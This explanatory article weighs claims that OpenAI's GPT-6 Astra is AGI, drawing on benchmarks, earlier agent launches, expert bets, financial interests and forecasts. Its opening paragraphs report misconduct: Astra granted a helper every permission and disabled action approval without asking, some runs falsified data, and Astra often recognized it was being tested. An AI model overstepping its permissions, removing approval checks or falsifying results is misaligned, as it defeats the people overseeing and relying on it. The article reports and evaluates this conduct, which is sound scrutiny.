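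OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with both models. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper to monitor and repair failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission in its connected apps and switched off approval for individual actions. A user could easily miss this kind of mistake because the helper would appear to work.

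Astra also often recognizes tests, which makes its results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum effort. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

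OpenAI's evidence supports a limited version of its claim, that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests. It doesn't support the idea that Astra reliably stays within its instructions, which the British results give good reason to doubt.

### What outside testers concluded

Early independent results can also mislead. On launch day, before he had tried Astra, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis's finding that it was level with Sol on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for many tests. OpenAI's own table included these scores, and Astra ranked fourth of the six models in it. By September 9, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index, and Astra was tied for first.

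| Intelligence Index | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| September 9, newer version | 53 | 47 | 53 |

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 because the tests changed, not because the model got worse. Neither version is definitively correct, since each uses a particular selection of tests, and that selection can determine whether a new model appears to have made progress. Astra's later tie is probably more informative because Astra clearly led Sol on some of the harder tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 59% and Fable 5.1 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a wider gap than OpenAI had claimed.

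Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* came out after OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor in late September, but it still used the launch-day scores to argue that outside findings contradicted OpenAI's. It also reported a 250% price increase from Sol to Astra, but the rise from $4 to $10 per million input tokens is 150%. The review is still useful for its list of areas in which Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol, including customer service and reasoning across long documents.

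Epoch AI's results are also mixed. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* that Astra set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and made a small gain on a set of unsolved mathematical problems. In a section on science and mathematics, OpenAI's launch post quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham as calling the moment "end of one era, start of another". Burnham also helped run a test of models on Epoch staff's own work, in which no model produced anything Epoch would have accepted without changes. That result is compatible with his statement, but the launch post, which is an advertisement, includes only the statement.

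### Two earlier launches

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". It said Devin had resolved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems without help, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier unaided result. It also released a video of Devin completing a paid job from Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, examined the video and argued that Devin hadn't done what the client asked and had spent time fixing errors in code it had written itself.

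In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research lab Answer.AI described a month of using Devin. They couldn't predict which tasks would work. Of the 20 they tried, Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. That 15% success rate is close to the 13.86% benchmark score that Cognition had reported. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different and the sample was tiny, but anyone who knew the benchmark score would have expected Devin to fail most of the time.

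Later agents have met much of Devin's promise for well-defined programming. Most of Devin's critics would have found the idea of the Bun port absurd. They were right about Devin as it launched, but anyone who concluded that agents wouldn't do substantial programming for many years was wrong. Agents haven't yet met the broader promise of a software engineer, since OpenAI's own agents were still failing most of the company's longer internal tasks in October 2026.

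Manus, from the startup Butterfly Effect, followed in March 2025. Its makers presented it as a general AI agent and showed it screening résumés, researching property and analyzing stocks. TechCrunch reporter Kyle Wiggers asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich, book a flight and reserve a table, but it completed none of these tasks. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review had better results with research tasks and compared it to a capable intern, although Manus sometimes crashed or got stuck at paywalls.

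Seven months later, Manus ranked first in the initial Remote Labor Index results but still failed nearly all the freelance projects. In 2026, Fable 5 failed most of them. Today's always-on agents can shop and pay, which fulfills part of the original promise, but Duet is still weak at booking.

Skeptics also dismissed Manus as a "wrapper", a layer of software around other companies' models. This was fair, since its makers confirmed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched agents with a similar design in 2026, which suggests that some people were wrong to conclude that the product didn't matter because it was a wrapper.

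## Weighing executives, critics and forecasters

Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as Forrester reports. All three know more about AI than most of their readers, so their opinions deserve some weight, but how much depends on what each of them meant, what they had seen, and whether they would have said the same thing whatever the evidence.

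### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's remarks were more cautious than his slogan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as saying it's "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reports him saying that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to roughly this model. Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

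Brockman didn't give a definition that would settle whether a model is AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, and he called it a "blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He also said in that interview that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol), Astra itself or the next one. If GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been AGI, Astra's new scores can't be the main reason for the claim.

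He came closest to a definition when he asked whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what they need. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by keeping notes in a "scratchpad". On this view, an always-on agent with good notes could qualify, and much of the dispute over continual learning would no longer matter. But he didn't say how well the agent has to learn, or how anyone would check.

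Brockman had been more specific in the spring. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be jagged but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra doesn't seem to meet that standard. Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or sent back everything it produced for them, and it missed at least one requirement on more than two-thirds of its attempts at a test of professional documents. Brockman was describing a minimum level across tasks, so excellent results elsewhere can't make up for these failures.

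Huang has said twice in 2026 that AGI has been achieved. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this definition of AGI, which is narrower than most. Huang imagined an agent creating an app that briefly became a hit, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

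In September, Huang gave no definition of AGI. He congratulated OpenAI in a post, said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an earlier version, which he deleted, put the number at 300,000. Either number measures how much computing went into Astra, which is poor evidence of what Astra can do. It's also unclear what was new in September if AGI had already arrived in March, with agents like OpenClaw.

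### Which proposed tests Astra has taken

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) came out a week after the launch. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, points out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, including these:

- The Imitation Game, or Turing test: hold a conversation that people can't tell from a human's.
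- The Lovelace Test: create something that the system's designers can't explain from its design.
- The Wozniak Coffee Test: make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- The Robot Student Test: take university courses and earn a degree.
- The Nilsson Employment Test: do the jobs that people do for pay.

The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions either. Its summary of Astra's testing covers reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, security, science and professional work. That range is wide, but it includes nothing like working in an unfamiliar kitchen or completing a degree.

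Astra's missing test results don't count as failures. Astra would probably do well in many written exams, and the Coffee Test is partly a test of the robot. But Brockman and Huang made a positive claim, so the missing results are a bigger problem for them than for someone who says we don't know yet.

The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. The best results of five separate models could be mistaken for evidence of a single AGI. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of the two statements, which made the company's AI look more capable than ever, but the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra formalized and verified it afterward.

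### The ten tasks in Marcus's bet

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. The two agreed that AI being able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They describe the tasks as ranging from things ordinary adults can do to the limits of what the most proficient people can do.

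| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description |
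| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

A panel of judges will decide, and can take months to do so. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed if it takes modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. This rule is sensible because companies have little financial incentive to prove that a model understands a film.

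Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, all for charity. At those odds Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even, so he was very confident. The bet is much weaker evidence of what Marcus believed, since anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91% should have been happy to take Marcus's side.

Marcus gave the standing in a tentative first reaction to Astra, which a forum thread, gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, reproduces. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. This is one bettor's opinion rather than a ruling, and several tasks now look closer than that:

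- **Checking proofs.** AI systems wrote millions of lines of Lean in the autumn. But Marcus and Brundage later clarified the task as 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and formalizing other people's papers is different from writing a proof in Lean from the start.
- **Video games.** Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score shows that it can quickly learn small puzzle games. The bet requires almost any new game, including fast ones.
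- **Programming.** The Bun port was more than 50 times as long as the bet requires, but the agents were copying the behavior of an existing program.
- **Discovery.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well be important enough. The bet also requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge was heavily involved.

Even if the judges accepted all four, Brundage would need four more. Astra tends to guess when it lacks an answer, which remains a problem for the obituaries and the legal briefs.

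### Whether critics move the goalposts

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by switching from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which Marcus helped write, to the list of ten tasks in his bet. The simplest version of this charge doesn't fit the dates, because Marcus agreed to the list before that definition came out, and 20 months before Astra. The list is also easier than his earlier proposals, which included physical tasks such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

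But Forrester has a point about the difficulty. Only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that did everything at those levels would still fall two short of the eight passes in the bet. People who can't write a Pulitzer-quality book are still generally intelligent. Under the bet's wording, eight passes are strong evidence of generality, but six don't rule it out. Passing the tasks could therefore help confirm that a system is AGI, but failing them is weak evidence that it isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would be a fairer standard for Marcus to apply.

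Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026) that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Marcus said much the same about Astra in September. But "flexibility" has no pass mark, so he could repeat the objection however good agents become. The bet is much better in this respect because judges can rule against him.

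An older complaint about Marcus is harder for him to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they need true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds new ones. One of its examples is Marcus's January 2020 essay on GPT-2. Each failure may have been real, but he was often wrong to conclude that models of this kind would keep failing at such tasks.

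Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a similar argument about Astra. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a system could match most adults at nearly everything and still have a few such weaknesses.

Sometimes the whole field has changed its standard for AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that for decades people thought the Turing test was almost impossible to pass and a strong indicator of AGI. Brockman's interviewer said in September that AI had obviously passed that point long ago, but neither the interviewer nor Brockman took this to mean that AGI had arrived then. Dropping the test may be reasonable if talking like a person proved easier than people expected. But anyone who drops a test after a machine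 passes it should name the next test before the next machine is ready.

Enthusiasts adjust their criteria too. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by four abilities that its author would "probably" have listed in 2018, such as planning and achieving goals. The author admits that the models fall short of what people usually mean by AGI, for example in continual learning, and calls them "minimum viable AGI". He told one critic that he wasn't attempting a rigorous argument. Criteria that someone reconstructs eight years later, after using the models, are much weaker evidence than criteria recorded at the time.

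Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, before it assessed Astra, and did not change them. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. The first of its four stages of AGI sets a low bar, requiring only that a system work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most other definitions would class such a system as narrow AI. Forrester found that Astra barely reached this stage, with learning that "dies with the run" and unreliable collaboration.

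### What a financial interest shows

Huang sells the chips that OpenAI trains its models on, and TechSpot said both his declarations sounded like attempts to sell more of them. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation above $1 trillion. Critics have interests too. Marcus is well known as a skeptic, has written several books about AI, and has campaigned for years for a rival approach that builds in explicit symbols and rules. Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a guidance session.

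None of this makes anyone wrong. If Astra were AGI, Huang would still be selling chips. An interest matters because it makes a person likely to say something whether or not it's true, so hearing them say it tells us less. Bayes' rule puts this in a formula:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance they'd say it if true) / (chance they'd say it if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader guesses that a chip seller would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. If the seller announces it, the reader should multiply the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, 1.5, which raises the estimate to about 27%. If a lifelong critic announces it instead, and the reader thinks there was a 50% chance of that if it were true and only 2% if it were false, the ratio is 25 and the estimate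 should rise to about 86%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

Huang's statement also shouldn't count as independent support for Brockman's. Both were talking about the same model, and their companies are close partners. Someone who had already taken Brockman's opinion into account would have little reason to change their view again when Huang spoke three days later.

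An executive's interests can also change. Sam Altman said earlier in 2026 that AGI was "not a super useful term", then said in July that he believed we were now in the singularity, a term for runaway technological change. Gizmodo suggests that he played AGI down when competitors were doing well. That is a guess about his motives, but it's a good reason to compare an executive's statements at a launch with the same person's statements in a bad quarter.

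### When a declaration had legal effect

For several years, under its earlier agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). This gave OpenAI a possible reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to resist. In October 2025 they agreed on an independent panel, which gave neither company the final say, and Microsoft secured rights to the technology until 2032.

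On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). On April 27, they announced an amendment to the contract. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

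Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. Exame adds that the deal no longer includes a panel or requires OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The AGI clause may therefore have been dropped as part of a wider settlement, so we can't infer from its removal whether either company thought AGI was near.

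The terms announced in April made talking about AGI much less risky. A formal declaration in January 2026 would have gone to outside experts and might have changed what two very large companies owed each other. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his remark had no consequences under the new terms. He is clearly enthusiastic about Astra and might well have said the same thing under the old clause, but he would have needed to choose his words more carefully.

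### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of AGI do not all predict the same event, though people often quote them as if they did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about AGI, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists among the proposed tests. The Metaculus dates below are as of July 26, 2026.

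| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including conversation, school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set, including a two-hour conversation test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
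| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert apparently thinks AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not, though combining two medians this way is only approximate. A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would overstate their confidence.

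The table gives some idea of what causes the disagreement. The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, although both questions were on the same site and drew similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900), so most of that gap must come from the definitions. The institute's experts and superforecasters had the same definition, so the gap of only three years between their dates comes from their beliefs.

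It is harder to tell how much of the 18-year gap between the second Metaculus question and the institute's experts comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. The institute's definition sets a much higher standard for office work, since a system that was only average at one desk job would fail, but only Metaculus requires a robot. People who forecast AI as a hobby may also expect faster progress than a recruited panel does. Separating these effects would require asking the same people both questions. In the older survey, two descriptions of automation produced dates 69 years apart, which suggests that wording alone could explain this gap but doesn't prove that it does.

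According to Epoch AI, forecasters also disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about real work. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still have very different dates for AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks reveal little. In Epoch's data, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on FrontierMath. But skeptics can also expect fast progress on tests, so a new record in mathematics may not, and by their own reasoning should not, change their minds.

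AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts a narrower milestone than AGI called an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. This could happen while agents still fail at freelance design projects and make shopping mistakes such as ordering too many eggs. The group's forecasters think an automated coder would speed up AI research and bring other milestones closer, but that is a separate prediction and could be wrong even if the first is right.

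All these forecasts predate Astra, METR's November update and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The forecasters might give earlier dates now, at least for definitions that depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

### Errors in both directions

*2025 in AI predictions* grades old forecasts, and several were much too optimistic. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 gets "mostly false". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. But less than a year after his deadline, another company's model, working with a mathematician, solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. McLau's prediction was wrong as stated, but he was far closer than the forecasters who had expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until about 2035.

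According to Epoch AI, forecasters as a group also overestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise in 2025, though Epoch didn't think they should change their views much as a result. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Skeptics of agents have also changed their views. Wiblin reports that Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. Opinions that change this much in a few months probably depend too much on the latest model.

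Forrester claims that the first stage of AGI came "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", but its own 2025 forecast was for some time between 2026 and 2030, so the stage arrived within its predicted range. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025, and by his own account he was right. That was a safe prediction, though, because it would have been correct even if one system had done four of the tasks in one year.

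### How far an opinion should change your mind

The first thing to look for is what the speaker wrote down before the result came in. Brockman's remark in the spring is more useful than his slogan in September because it can be shown to be wrong. A reporter could ask him which intellectual tasks on a computer Astra still can't do, and whether he expects the next model to do them. If a speaker has never said what would count as AGI, their opinion is mostly evidence of how they feel about the product.

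A track record should include every forecast a person has made, because one memorable hit or miss is weak evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should be wrong about four times in ten. If someone made ten independent forecasts at 60% and all of them failed, we'd have good reason to stop listening, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of that result. Few executives make enough dated predictions with probabilities for anyone to check their calibration.

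Access to a system matters more for some questions than for others. Brockman says that instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written to help its earlier models now make Astra perform worse. An outsider couldn't have known this at launch, and it suggests that the model needs less guidance. But having used Astra for months gives him no special authority on what "AGI" means. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got early access to Astra and skeptics didn't. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions from either side, because the enthusiasts had been selected for access and the skeptics were guessing about a system they hadn't tried.

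Finally, statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight. Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and probably "a genuine advance", which counts for more than his objections do, though he also claimed that its use of symbolic models vindicated him. On the day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Such a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, so it helps to check whether the company then gives anything up. Three weeks later, OpenAI shelved the planned release of Astra's successor. That decision is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about controlling the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was AGI.
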